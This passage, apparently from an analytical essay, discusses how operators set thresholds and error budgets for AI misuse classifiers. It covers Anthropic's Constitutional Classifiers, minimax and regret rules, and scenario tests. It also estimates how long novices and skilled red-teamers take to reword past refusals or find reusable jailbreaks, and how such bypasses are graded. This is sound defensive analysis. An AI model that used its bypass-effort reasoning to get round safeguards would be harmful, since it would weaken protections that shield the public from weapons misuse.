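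Coarse scores can waste scarce review time or leave it unused. When Bista and colleagues applied conformal calibration to GPT-4o's scores, which took ten different values, the nearest threshold within the 1% cap on false positives gave a rate of only 0.1%, and the share of phishing and spam caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. Averaging three runs of the model gave 105 different values, and the false positive rate rose to 0.5% and the share caught to 73.2%.

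### Anthropic's 0.1% target

Anthropic's researchers use a false positive budget to develop their guardrails. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives every classifier it compares the same budget, a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, then measures how well each one stops red-teamers. This is the Neyman–Pearson problem in practice. Fixing the budget makes comparisons fairer, because a classifier can't look safer just by refusing more.

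The target carried over only loosely to live traffic. The first system, which used separate classifiers for requests and answers, refused 0.073% of live traffic, and the second, which used a single classifier that reads each answer together with the request, refused 0.038%. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the first system and two in 226,000 against the second. If the systems were equally strong, the second would do at least this well about a quarter of the time, so these counts alone are weak evidence that it is stronger. But the second system also refused only about half as much live traffic. If the researchers had matched the two systems' refusal rates on live traffic, they could have given the second a stricter threshold, and its advantage would probably have been larger.

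The single classifier needed 50% more computing power, so the researchers put a classifier that used less in front of it. This first classifier only decides which exchanges the second should examine. A false positive at this stage uses a little extra computing power, but a miss is final because the exchange never reaches the second classifier. The researchers therefore based the first threshold on misses rather than false positives, setting it to flag the vast majority of their red-team examples. At that threshold, it passed on about 10% of traffic. They set the second classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone. Together, the two refused 0.036% of production traffic and used about 28% as much computing power as the original system.

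The final version, which had the 0.05% refusal rate in shadow deployment, replaces the first classifier with a probe that passed about 5.5% of traffic on to the next stage. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, estimates that this system would add roughly 1% to the compute used by Claude Opus 4.

All four systems stayed below 0.1% in production, so Anthropic could have used stricter thresholds without exceeding its own target. A sample of live traffic would have shown how much stricter. The paper uses 0.1% as a calibration target and doesn't derive it from the harm a refusal or an attack causes. The main dispute about error budgets is whether an operator can defend such a number without knowing those harms.

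### Does a budget hide a cost ratio?

Critics can say that an error budget only appears to avoid putting a value on harm, and Neyman and Pearson's proof supports them. To find the best rule for a given cap, they minimise the false positive rate minus k times the share of harmful items caught, and then set k to whatever value makes the cap hold. This makes k the relative weight of the two errors. Zhang and colleagues describe a method that uses the same link to handle caps on several classes, by converting the caps into weights on the errors. An operator who chooses the middle threshold because of a 0.1% cap is still acting as if R were between 300 and 6,000.

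The implied ratio also changes with prevalence. If harmful requests rise from 10 a day to 100, an operator with an R of 1,000 should switch to the strict threshold, but one with a 0.1% budget would stay at the middle threshold and miss 20 a day instead of five. That choice now implies an R between 30 and 600, although a miss is no less harmful than before. Similarly, using the same 0.1% cap for the fraud and biological weapons guardrails makes sense in terms of costs only if differences in prevalence and in the classifiers happen to offset the difference in harm.

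Defenders of budgets can accept all of this and reply that the ratio is a by-product. Tong, Xia and colleagues recommend a cap when people can't agree on costs, or when they find it morally unacceptable to weigh costs against benefits at all. Someone who thinks of privacy as a right may also think it consistent to keep the cap when prevalence rises, on the grounds that having more criminals doesn't reduce what the operator owes to everyone else.

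A budget is also easier to check. An outside auditor with access to a classifier could run it on 100,000 recent benign requests and, if it flagged no more than 83, conclude with 95% confidence that the false positive rate was at most 0.1%. No comparable test exists for R, which is somebody's judgement. Users can hold a company to a published refusal rate even if they don't know how much harm the company thinks a biological attack would do. But this test doesn't measure misses, so a classifier that never flags anything would pass it.

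The critics are right that choosing a cap involves a value judgement, and Neyman and Pearson never denied it. They compared the choice to deciding how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, which depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, how dangerous released criminals are and current public views on punishment. They wrote that mathematics could be used to control the errors, but that the balance between them "must be left to the investigator".

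The objection about prevalence is harder to answer. Few people who accept a 0.1% cap at ten harmful requests a day would keep it at 10,000, when the middle threshold would let 2,000 through. They accept the cap because they expect conditions to stay roughly the same. An operator can therefore publish the cap together with the prevalence it assumes and the prevalence at which the parties will renegotiate it. Calculating the implied range of R can also show that a cap is badly set. If the range is 30 to 600 for a guardrail against mass-casualty weapons, people who have never agreed on a ratio may still agree that these values are too low.

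## Choosing when the range of costs stays wide

Some operators can narrow R only to a wide range and don't want to cap one type of error instead. Suppose interviews leave R anywhere from 100 to 10,000. In the running example, the lenient threshold is best below 300, the middle one from 300 to 6,000 and the strict one above that. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing a threshold without settling on one ratio. The rules often disagree, and some give a different answer if the operator measures costs in units of misses instead of false positives.

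### Minimax cost

The oldest of these rules is Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst expected cost is smallest. According to MacTutor's biography *Abraham Wald*, he defined minimax rules in a 1939 paper that treated hypothesis testing and estimation as cases of one general decision problem. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) extended the theory to a wider class of problems.

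Here are the daily costs of the three thresholds at each end of the range, in units of one false positive. The last two rows give the regret, which is how much more a threshold costs than the best of the three at that ratio.

| | Strict | Middle | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if R is 100 | 10,050 | 1,200 | 600 |
| Cost if R is 10,000 | 15,000 | 21,000 | 50,100 |
| Regret if R is 100 | 9,450 | 600 | 0 |
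| Regret if R is 10,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 35,100 |

The worst-case costs are 15,000, 21,000 and 50,100, so minimax cost selects the strict threshold. Every threshold costs more as R rises, so the worst case is always at the top of the range. Minimax cost therefore gives the same result as assuming that R is 10,000.

This is a special case of a result proved in *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012). When a developer has a list of possible costs for each kind of error, the minimax classifier is either the best one for a single entry on the list or the minimax one for some pair of entries, however long the list is.

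### Minimax regret

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage rejects minimax cost as "utterly untenable for statistics". In his example, a person suspects that a ladder is defective. Buying a new one costs 1 unit. Using the old one brings a benefit of 1 if it is sound and an injury worth 10 if it isn't. A person following minimax cost would throw the ladder away. They would do so even if they could test it for free with 99% accuracy, because trusting the test would have an expected cost of 1.09 if the ladder were defective, slightly more than the certain cost of 1 for buying a new one.

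Savage's alternative is to minimise the largest regret, a quantity he calls "loss". Throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2, and using a defective one has a regret of 9. Always throwing the ladder away therefore has a largest regret of 2, while following the test reduces it to 0.09, which gives the person a reason to look at the evidence.

Regret also excludes costs that the decision can't affect. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) gives the example of planning how much electricity generation to build. Under minimax cost, the answer could depend heavily on the cost of hydrogen infrastructure, which is hard to estimate and has nothing to do with generating capacity. For a guardrail's operator, the equivalent is harm done by attackers who never use the company's model. That harm may be enormous in some scenarios, but it is the same at every threshold, so it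 cancels out when regret is calculated.

In the running example, the largest regret is 9,450 for the strict threshold, 6,000 for the middle one and 35,100 for the lenient one. The middle threshold is the minimax regret choice because its largest regret is the smallest of the three.

Savage also allows choosing between options at random. If the operator applied the strict threshold to a random four in every 11 requests and the middle one to the rest, the regret would be about 3,800 at both ends of the range. Savage points out that minimax solutions often equalise the losses in this way. For a guardrail, though, a random threshold gives attackers a reason to resend their requests.

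The modern case for the rule is that it limits how much worse a decision can be than the best one available. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, study doctors who treat a patient when the predicted risk of illness exceeds a threshold. They favour maximum regret as a standard because a procedure with small maximum regret is close to the best choice in every situation considered possible.

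Savage was more guarded and found minimax regret persuasive mainly when the largest regret is small. In that case, someone urged to choose differently can answer that they have little to lose by keeping their choice but might lose a great deal by switching. The middle threshold only partly meets this condition. Its largest regret is far below the lenient threshold's but is two-thirds of the strict one's, and at an R of 10,000 its cost is 40% higher than that of the best choice.

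### Weighing the best case against the worst

An operator may find it too pessimistic to consider only the worst case. In 1951, the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested taking a weighted average of each option's best and worst cases. The decision-maker gives the best case more weight the more optimistic they want to be. When costs are measured in false positives, the strict threshold has the lowest average cost if the best case gets less than about 40% of the weight. The middle threshold has the lowest from there to about 98%, and the lenient one above that.

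The rule ignores every result between the best and the worst, and Hurwicz had an argument for this. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) sets out a simplified version. If you know nothing about which state of the world is true, it shouldn't matter which state brings which result. It also shouldn't matter how finely you divide the states, so if two states lead to the same result under every option, you can merge them. Together with some mild conditions on preferences, these assumptions imply that only the best and worst results count. The conditions include that an option is at least as good as another if it does at least as well in every state.

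Under Hurwicz's conditions, two options with the same best and worst cases are equally good, even if one costs less in some states and never costs more. Suppose one option costs 1, 10 and 10 in three possible states and another costs 1, 1 and 10. Most people would insist on choosing the second, but adding that requirement makes the conditions contradict each other. The operator can use the middle states to break ties only by giving up one of the assumptions that express complete ignorance. An operator who has interviewed a panel is not completely ignorant anyway, and would have good reason not to treat an R of 100 and an R of 3,000 as interchangeable.

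### Doubt about prevalence

So far the operator has known the prevalence but not the costs. The same rules also apply in the opposite case, and they work more smoothly there.

With a known R, the expected cost per request is:

prevalence × R × miss rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

If prevalence could be anything from 0 to 100%, the worst-case expected cost is the larger of R × miss rate and the false positive rate. A stricter threshold lowers the first and raises the second, so the worst case is smallest where they are equal. At that threshold, the expected cost is the same at every prevalence. According to MacTutor's biography, Wald's 1939 paper proved that minimax rules have this constant-risk property.

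If R is 1, the operator should choose the threshold where the two error rates are equal. The rule is useless for rare and serious harms. Suppose R is 1,000 and the ROC curve runs straight from the strict threshold to the corner where the guardrail refuses everything. The two terms are then equal when the guardrail refuses about 98% of harmless requests, because the rule allows for the possibility that nearly every user is an attacker.

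An operator who can bound the prevalence of harmful requests gets a more sensible answer. If R is 1,000 and harmful requests number between 1 and 100 a day, the costs and regrets are the same as in the table above, because the expected cost of misses depends on R multiplied by the number of harmful requests. The operator would again choose the strict threshold under minimax cost and the middle one under minimax regret. Measuring costs in units of one miss would divide every figure by 1,000 and leave both choices unchanged.

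The operator often has some idea of which prevalences are likely but can't give exact probabilities. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) proposes a rule for this case and motivates it with an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on the first urn. No single probability can explain this, since they would have to think that red and black each had less than an even chance in the second urn.

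Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected value. If someone thinks the second urn could hold anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls, the lowest expected value of a $100 bet on either colour is $30, compared with $50 for the first urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if they follow this rule. Under the distinctive axiom, uncertainty aversion, someone who likes two options equally never thinks a random mixture of them is worse, and may prefer it as a hedge.

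For the guardrail, suppose there are either 1 or 100 harmful requests a day, R is 1,000, and the operator thinks the chance of the higher figure is between 10% and 40%. Expected costs are highest at 40%, where the average is 40.6 harmful requests a day. They are then about 12,000 for the strict threshold, 9,100 for the middle one and 20,400 for the lenient one. An operator following the rule would therefore choose the middle threshold, and would choose the strict one only if they couldn't rule out a chance above about 60%. The rule is still cautious, but much less extreme than planning for 100 harmful requests every day.

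Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem allows for many probabilities but only one way of valuing outcomes, so it suits only some doubts about R. The number of people an attack would kill is a matter of fact, and the operator can treat it like an unknown prevalence. How much privacy is worth giving up to prevent an attack is a question of value, and an operator who can't answer it lacks the single scale of values that the theorem assumes.

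### The unit of cost changes the answer

The first table measures costs in units of one false positive, which treats the cost of a false positive as fixed and the cost of a miss as uncertain. An operator could equally well fix the cost of a miss. The table below uses the same range of R and the same error rates, but its unit is the cost of one miss.

| | Strict | Middle | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
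| Cost if R is 100 | 100.5 | 12 | 6 |
| Cost if R is 10,000 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 5.01 |
| Regret if R is 100 | 94.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Regret if R is 10,000 | 0 | 0.6 | 3.51 |

When costs are measured in false negatives instead of false positives, the worst costs for the strict, middle and lenient thresholds are 100.5, 12 and 6, and the largest regrets are 94.5, 6 and 3.51. Minimizing either the worst cost or the largest regret now leads to the lenient threshold. With costs in false positives, minimizing the worst cost led to the strict threshold, and minimizing the largest regret led to the middle one.

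The arithmetic is right in both tables, but R = 100 means something different in each. In the first, it means that misses do little harm, so nothing very bad can happen at that end of the range. In the second, it means that wrong refusals do a lot of harm, so refusing 10,000 harmless requests a day is a disaster. A cautious rule concentrates on the end where the stakes look highest, and the unit used to measure costs determines which end that is. The unit also affects which threshold Hurwicz's rule picks. When costs are measured in misses, the rule picks the lenient threshold until the best case gets about 67% of the weight, and the strict one only above 99%.

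The operator should use as the unit whichever error has the better-known cost. For a guardrail against biological weapons, that favours counting in false positives, because people have a fair idea of what a refusal does to a student or a virologist but little idea of what a miss does. A bank's fraud monitor may be the other way round. The bank knows what an average fraud costs, but not how to value a stranger reading an innocent customer's messages, so it should count in misses. With misses as the unit, the same range of R supports a much more lenient threshold.

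Both costs may be uncertain. Suppose a wrong refusal costs between $1 and $10 and a miss costs between $1,000 and $10,000, so that R again runs from 100 to 10,000. Both rules now pick the middle threshold. Its worst cost is $30,000, compared with $105,000 for the strict threshold and $51,000 for the lenient one. Its largest regret is $6,000, compared with $94,500 for the strict threshold and $35,100 for the lenient one.

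Averaging over the range doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the operator thinks R lies between 100 and 100,000 and considers each tenfold step equally likely, which statisticians call a log-uniform distribution. The average of R is:

(100,000 − 100) / ln(1,000) ≈ 14,500

That is above 6,000, so the strict threshold has the lowest expected cost in false positives. To find the expected cost in misses, the operator has to average 1/R instead:

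(1/100 − 1/100,000) / ln(1,000) ≈ 0.00145

This is equivalent to an R of about 690, which favours the middle threshold. Large values of R dominate the first average and small ones dominate the second. An operator who can express both costs in dollars should divide the average cost of a miss by the average cost of a false positive. The result is 14,500 if only the cost of a miss is uncertain, 690 if only the cost of a false positive is uncertain, and about 3,200 if the uncertainty is split evenly between the two on a logarithmic scale.

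Comparing ratios of costs instead of differences makes the unit irrelevant. For R between 100 and 10,000, the strict threshold can cost up to 16.75 times as much as the best choice, the middle one up to 2 times and the lenient one up to 3.34 times. These ratios are the same in both tables, and the middle threshold does best by this measure. However, the measure treats doubling a trivial cost as equivalent to doubling a catastrophic one. Someone who worries about bioweapons because the stakes might be huge would not accept that.

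### Several permissible thresholds

Some philosophers think an operator in this position shouldn't expect theory to determine a single threshold. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, distinguishes a person who has an exact probability but can't work out what it is from one who has no exact probability. Levi thinks it can be rational to have no exact probability, and that how people value outcomes can be indeterminate in the same way. An option is then permissible if it is best under at least one combination of probabilities and values that the person hasn't ruled out.

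For R between 100 and 10,000, all three thresholds are permissible, but switching the guardrail off isn't, because it is best only when R is below 20. These results don't depend on the unit of cost. Levi notes that the scale of each way of valuing outcomes is arbitrary, so an amount of cost at one value of R has no fixed equivalent at another. Unlike minimax rules, Levi's rule doesn't compare such amounts, because it depends only on which option is best at each R.

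The statistician Peter Walley proposed a more permissive test, which excludes an option only if some single rival is better in every case. Levi illustrates the difference with two bets. One wins $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, and the other wins $55 if it is false and loses $45 if it is true. Declining both pays nothing. At every probability, at least one of the bets has a positive expected value, so declining is never best and Levi forbids it. But each bet is worse than declining at some probabilities, so Walley allows declining.

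The fourth threshold from the discussion of ROC curves, which refuses 0.5% of harmless requests and misses 15% of harmful ones, is like declining the bets. It is not the best choice at any value of R, but each of the other three thresholds is worse than it at some values, so Walley would permit it and Levi would not. Minimax regret with costs measured in false positives would select it, because its largest regret is 5,000 and the middle threshold's is 6,000.

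The two tests agree if the operator can mix thresholds at random, because a mixture of the middle and strict thresholds beats the fourth at every R. Walley thinks it reasonable to assume that such mixtures are available, while Levi thinks they usually aren't. An operator who doesn't want to randomise might find the fourth threshold a good compromise when nobody knows which threshold is best, even though the fourth never is.

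Neither test ranks the thresholds it permits. Levi lets people use a secondary criterion to choose among them, such as which has the least bad worst case, but doesn't require any particular one. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* similarly separates two standards. It calls a choice objectively rational if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if it has the higher minimum expected value. An operator could use the first standard to reject thresholds that nobody can defend and the second to choose among the rest, while admitting that a critic who chose differently wouldn't be making a mistake. In a thesis that discusses Levi's and Walley's rules and their use in climate decisions, Bradley reaches largely negative conclusions and thinks that deciding under such severe uncertainty is bound to be difficult.

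### Unlimited harm

Critics say worst-case rules lead to absurd caution when nobody can put an upper limit on the possible harm. When costs are measured in false positives, minimax cost always uses the highest ratio in the range. If that ratio exceeds about 2 million, the rule requires the operator to refuse every request, even if nobody thinks such a high ratio is likely. Savage made the same complaint using the ladder example and called the rule "ultrapessimistic".

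Minimax regret can still lead to this outcome, but only when the top of the range is higher. If the bottom stays at 100 and the operator can't mix options, refusing everything minimizes the largest regret once the top exceeds about 4 million. Measuring costs in misses removes the problem at the top of the range. But if R might be close to zero, because a wrong refusal might be almost as bad as a miss or worse, the operator would have to switch the guardrail off to minimize the maximum cost.

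Defenders can reply that the rule should consider the worst plausible average, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule does, instead of the worst imaginable outcome. In the earlier example of a disaster as bad as 10 billion false positives, an operator who is confident that the chance is at most one in a million can cap the disaster's contribution to R at 10,000. This answers the objection only if the operator can justify the one-in-a-million limit, and the evidence about catastrophes with fat tails rarely supports such a limit. Wald himself, as quoted by Gilboa and Schmeidler, claimed only that minimax seemed "in general, to be a reasonable solution" when no prior probabilities exist or the experimenter doesn't know them.

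### Who sets the range

A related objection is that an operator who can't choose a value for R still has to choose two values for the ends of its range, and those values determine the threshold. In the running example, raising the top of the range from 10,000 to 12,500 changes the minimax regret choice from middle to strict. If the range starts above 300, only the middle and strict thresholds are in contention, and the minimax regret choice is strict when the midpoint of the range is above 6,000. An operator with a range of 1,000 to 50,000 would choose the strict threshold because the midpoint is 25,500. Almost all of that midpoint comes from the upper end, which is usually the number that people are least sure of.

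When a panel sets the range, one extreme answer can determine the threshold. Savage considered a group whose members value outcomes alike but disagree about probabilities, and suggested choosing the option that minimises the largest regret of any member. Savage called this rule "flagrantly undemocratic" because the number of people who hold an opinion makes no difference. In the panel that answered 500, 2,000, 4,000 and 40,000, the first three members all prefer the middle threshold, but the rule picks the strict one because the fourth would regret the middle threshold so much. It would do the same if 100 more people answered 2,000. Savage also noticed that members could gain influence by exaggerating.

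Every method needs some input, and a range is at least easier to defend than a single number. Savage imagined an investigator who considers every opinion that specialists would find reasonable and leaves out those they would agree are absurd. Readers can then check whether the range includes their own view. Dominitz and Manski's calculations also suggest that a credible restriction can help a great deal. When they allowed any pattern of risk across patients, prediction models of the wrong form had a large maximum regret. With a suitable threshold, the maximum regret was often close to zero once they assumed only that risk never falls as a patient characteristic rises. An operator may likewise gain more from ruling out part of the range than from debating which rule to apply to all of it.

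### An option that nobody chooses

Another oddity of minimax regret, which the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out, is that adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones, even if the new option isn't chosen. Suppose a vendor offers the operator another classifier, which would refuse 1.05% of harmless requests and miss 0.5% of harmful ones. At an R of 10,000, its cost is 11,000, which is 4,000 less than the strict threshold's, so the regret of every existing threshold rises by 4,000 at that end of the range.

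| Largest regret, in false positives | Strict | Middle | Lenient | Vendor's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the offer | 9,450 | 6,000 | 35,100 | – |
| After the offer | 9,450 | 10,000 | 39,100 | 9,905 |

The operator turns the vendor down and moves from the middle threshold to the strict one. Savage compares this to a customer who hears that the butcher has geese and therefore buys a duck instead of a chicken.

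Savage accepted that this would be absurd in a rule meant to find the best option, but he thought nobody claimed that minimax regret did so. He saw it as a rule of thumb for people who couldn't say what was best. Anyone with a fully consistent ranking of options would in effect have assigned probabilities already. Minimax cost avoids the oddity but ignores good evidence, as with the ladder. Savage also found the behaviour less strange in a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might settle on duck once goose became available, because the members who wanted goose would now have more to give up.

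The reply works better for a committee than for a company that has to explain its threshold to the public. Savage also became less confident, and the preface to the second edition lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. An operator who still wants to use minimax regret should fix the list of options before calculating anything and include only those they could adopt. Otherwise, someone who wanted a stricter threshold could get one by listing an expensive classifier they never intended to buy.

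## Testing thresholds against concrete scenarios

Every method so far starts with a number, such as a cost ratio or a cap on an error rate. An operator can instead start with particular people. People who would never agree on how many refusals equal one missed attack may still agree that a nurse should be able to look up a poison, or that a novice shouldn't get weapon instructions in an afternoon. The operator can turn such judgements into a test in five steps:

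1. List the people whose requests matter most, including harmless users whose requests look dangerous.
2. For each of them, work out what follows if the classifier flags the request and what follows if it doesn't.
3. State what result would be unacceptable.
4. Reject every threshold that produces an unacceptable result.
5. If more than one threshold is left, choose between them and write down the reason.

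The operator should finish the third step before seeing how any threshold performs. Otherwise it is too easy to pick limits that suit a threshold somebody already prefers.

### Four cases

Here is the test on the running example, with invented figures for each case.

A nurse asks how much of a toxin is dangerous and how soon symptoms appear, because a patient may have swallowed some. If the guardrail refuses, the nurse loses a few minutes and calls a poisons centre. If it allows the same question from a poisoner, the poisoner learns something found in most toxicology textbooks. Suppose users send 1,000 such questions a day, and the guardrail refuses 40% of them at the strict threshold, 8% at the middle one and 1% at the lenient one. These rates are far above the average for benign requests because the questions resemble harmful ones. The operator decides that refusing more than 10% is unacceptable.

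A security engineer sends 50 requests a day about their own company's code. The danger depends on what they ask for. In a list of cybersecurity uses published in July 2026, Anthropic classes debugging as benign, finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk, and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) as high-risk. Security professionals do all three. Each refusal interrupts the engineer's work, and frequent refusals will drive them to another tool. If an intruder sends the same request and gets an answer, the harm depends on whether they could have found that answer elsewhere. Suppose the guardrail blocks the engineer three times a day at the strict threshold, once every two days at the middle one, and once every 20 days at the lenient one. The operator allows at most one block a day.

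A novice wants help with a biological weapon and needs 50 answers. Each refused request takes an hour to reword, and attempts are independent. At the middle threshold, four requests in five fail, so the novice faces on average four refusals for every answer, which adds up to 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour days. The same calculation gives about 119 days at the strict threshold and six at the lenient one. The operator decides that the guardrail must delay a novice by at least two weeks.

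Finally, a skilled and persistent attacker learns from each refusal. In the red-teaming of Anthropic's final Constitutional Classifiers system, the one successful method took about 30 hours to find, and an attacker can reuse such a method. If a stricter threshold would add only a few hours, and the operator considers a reusable bypass found in under a week unacceptable, then every threshold fails.

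| Case | Limit | Strict | Middle | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | At most 10% of questions refused | 40%, fails | 8%, passes | 1%, passes |
| Security engineer | At most one block a day | 3, fails | 0.5, passes | 0.05, passes |
| Novice | At least 14 days' delay | 119, passes | 25, passes | 6, fails |
| Skilled attacker | At least a week to find a bypass | Fails | Fails | Fails |

No threshold passes in the last row, so that row can't help the operator choose one. It does show that the operator needs another defence against this attacker, such as a monitor that looks at whole accounts. Even a good defence might only send the attacker to a less protected model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, compares what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably, and its subtitle calls frontier AI "only as safe as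 its weakest model".

In the other three rows, only the middle threshold passes every test. The limits can be rough, since any limit from 8% to just under 40% for the nurse gives the same result, as does any delay from just over six days to 25 days for the novice. But if the operator were willing to refuse half of the nurse's questions and block the engineer four times a day, the strict threshold would also pass, and the operator would need a reason to prefer one of the two. They might choose the strict one because nobody can reverse a death, or the middle one because users who leave seldom come back. If the operator writes the reason down, a later reviewer can check whether it still holds.

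### Searching for the conditions in which a threshold fails

Planners have worked with scenarios since at least the 1950s, when Herman Kahn at the RAND Corporation wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might unfold. In the early 1970s, planners at Shell used scenarios to prepare managers for a sharp rise in the price of oil. These scenarios usually come without probabilities, which helps people take seriously a future they consider unlikely.

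A handful of scenarios can easily leave out the one that matters, so robust decision making uses a computer to look through thousands. Lempert and Popper trace the method to work they began separately at RAND in the early 1990s, on climate change and on the transition of communist economies in eastern Europe. It is meant for "deep uncertainty", which RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) defines as a situation where people don't know or don't agree on how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle in which analysts model each proposed policy under many possible futures and look for clusters of futures that expose its weaknesses. They then change the policy or decide that the weakness isn't worth fixing, and repeat the cycle until they settle on a policy.

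An early study compared a carbon tax, subsidies for low-carbon technology, both, and neither in 1,611 possible futures. All the futures fitted the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but their projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. The combination of tax and subsidy proved the most robust, so the analysts could recommend it without saying which future was most likely.

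An operator can do the same for a guardrail with a spreadsheet. Suppose R could be from 100 to 10,000, there could be from 1 to 100 harmful requests a day, and a threshold fails in any future where it costs over 50% more than the best of the three. The middle threshold then fails if R multiplied by the number of harmful requests a day is below about 1,500 or above about 112,000. If R is 10,000, for example, it fails once there are more than about 11 harmful requests a day, so an operator who adopts it can watch for a rise above that number.

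Picking the threshold that succeeds in the most scenarios is a problem because the count depends on how the analyst spaces the scenarios.

| Share of futures in which the threshold succeeds | Strict | Middle | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale | 27% | 71% | 43% |
| Futures evenly spaced on an ordinary scale | 87% | 34% | 2% |

When values of R are evenly spaced on an ordinary scale, half of them are above 5,000, so misses are very harmful in most of the futures. Counting futures weights them, even if nobody meant to. The limits of 1,500 and 112,000 don't depend on the spacing, so they are safer to report.

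### From red-team effort to expected harm

The two-week limit in the novice case was a guess. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting, can show what such a delay is worth. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary AI developer. Its main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm. (They call this amount a threshold, but "risk limit" avoids confusion with the classifier's threshold.)

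The developer first measures how long it takes to get around the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents a whole project, and red-teamers try to get useful answers to them. This gives a curve for each red-teamer showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given amount of time. For convenience, the developer adds the time red-teamers would have lost to a ban instead of banning their accounts. A separate team measures that time by trying to open new accounts.

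The next step converts time into harm:

expected harm a year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success, f(t) describes how long novices keep trying before they give up, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting t succeeds. Safeguards change only p(t). If a novice with an unrestricted assistant would reach some stage after 60 days, and getting the necessary answers past the safeguards adds 25 days, the novice reaches that stage after 85 days. The harm added by the assistant is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm if nobody had deployed it.

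Suppose 20 novices start a project each year. The project takes 60 days with an unrestricted assistant, and half of those still working give up every 30 days. One finished project in 100 leads to an attack, which kills 500 people on average. Without the assistant, these projects would cause one expected death a year.

| | Delay | Novices who finish | Expected deaths a year added by the assistant |
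|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail off | 0 days | 25% | 24 |
| Lenient | 6 days | 22% | 21 |
| Middle | 25 days | 14% | 13 |
| Strict | 119 days | 1.6% | 0.6 |

If the risk limit is five deaths a year, the middle threshold fails because the guardrail would have to delay a novice by about 62 days, not 14. Only the strict threshold causes that long a delay, and it has already failed the nurse and engineer scenarios.

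Other safeguards can resolve the conflict. Suppose the operator bans any account with ten flags in a week, and getting a new one takes two days. At the middle threshold, the novice's 200 refusals lead to 20 bans and 40 more days of delay, which reduces the added deaths to 4.6 a year. A novice who avoided bans by staying at nine flags a week would take even longer. The engineer, with two or three flags in a working week, would almost never lose an account at this threshold, but would lose one every week at the strict threshold, with 15 flags.

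A reusable bypass undoes most of this. If someone can find one in 30 hours, a novice who also takes that long loses only about four days, and the assistant adds about 22 deaths a year at any threshold. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of this kind. In their example, the expected harm took three months to pass the risk limit because attacks take time to prepare, so a developer who promised to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month would act in time. A month would be too long for a harm that takes only a few days and a handful of answers, and they do not solve that problem.

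The safety case also depends on the red team being at least as good as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues would pay red-teamers well for each success and give them no shares in the company, because anyone who profits from a launch has a reason not to find problems. They describe their calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs. Pessimistic inputs offer some protection, but too much pessimism could lead to "crying wolf" and burden developers needlessly.

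A developer can also argue for its safeguards without a numerical limit. An Anthropic deployment standard requires the company to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and lists seven criteria for showing this. A developer using such a standard doesn't have to estimate deaths, but an operator can't determine from the standard alone whether a 25-day delay is enough.

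### Grading a bypass

A reusable bypass can matter more than the threshold, so an operator needs a way to judge how severe a bypass is. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposed four criteria for this in June 2026, after a reported bypass led the US government to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or other common tools can do the same | Even experts work much faster |
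| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

The first two criteria describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the bypass could cause trouble. In the fuller draft that Anthropic published in July, the sum of the four scores determines one of five levels, from informational to critical, each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if the company has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the bypass is informational whatever its other scores.

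The capability gain from bypassing a model's safeguards depends on what else is available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let someone use a model to find the flaw before it was known would have been severe. The same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Cost ratios also need to be adjusted for what is already available.

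Adding the scores is defensible if each point represents a multiple of the harm, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. But the total can hide important differences. A bypass that scores one point on each criterion has the same total as one that gives experts dangerous new abilities but is narrow, laborious and secret. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting reviewers raise the level when a single output is severe enough on its own.

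Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a system in November for rating jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. The system is modelled on CVSS, the usual scale for the severity of software flaws.

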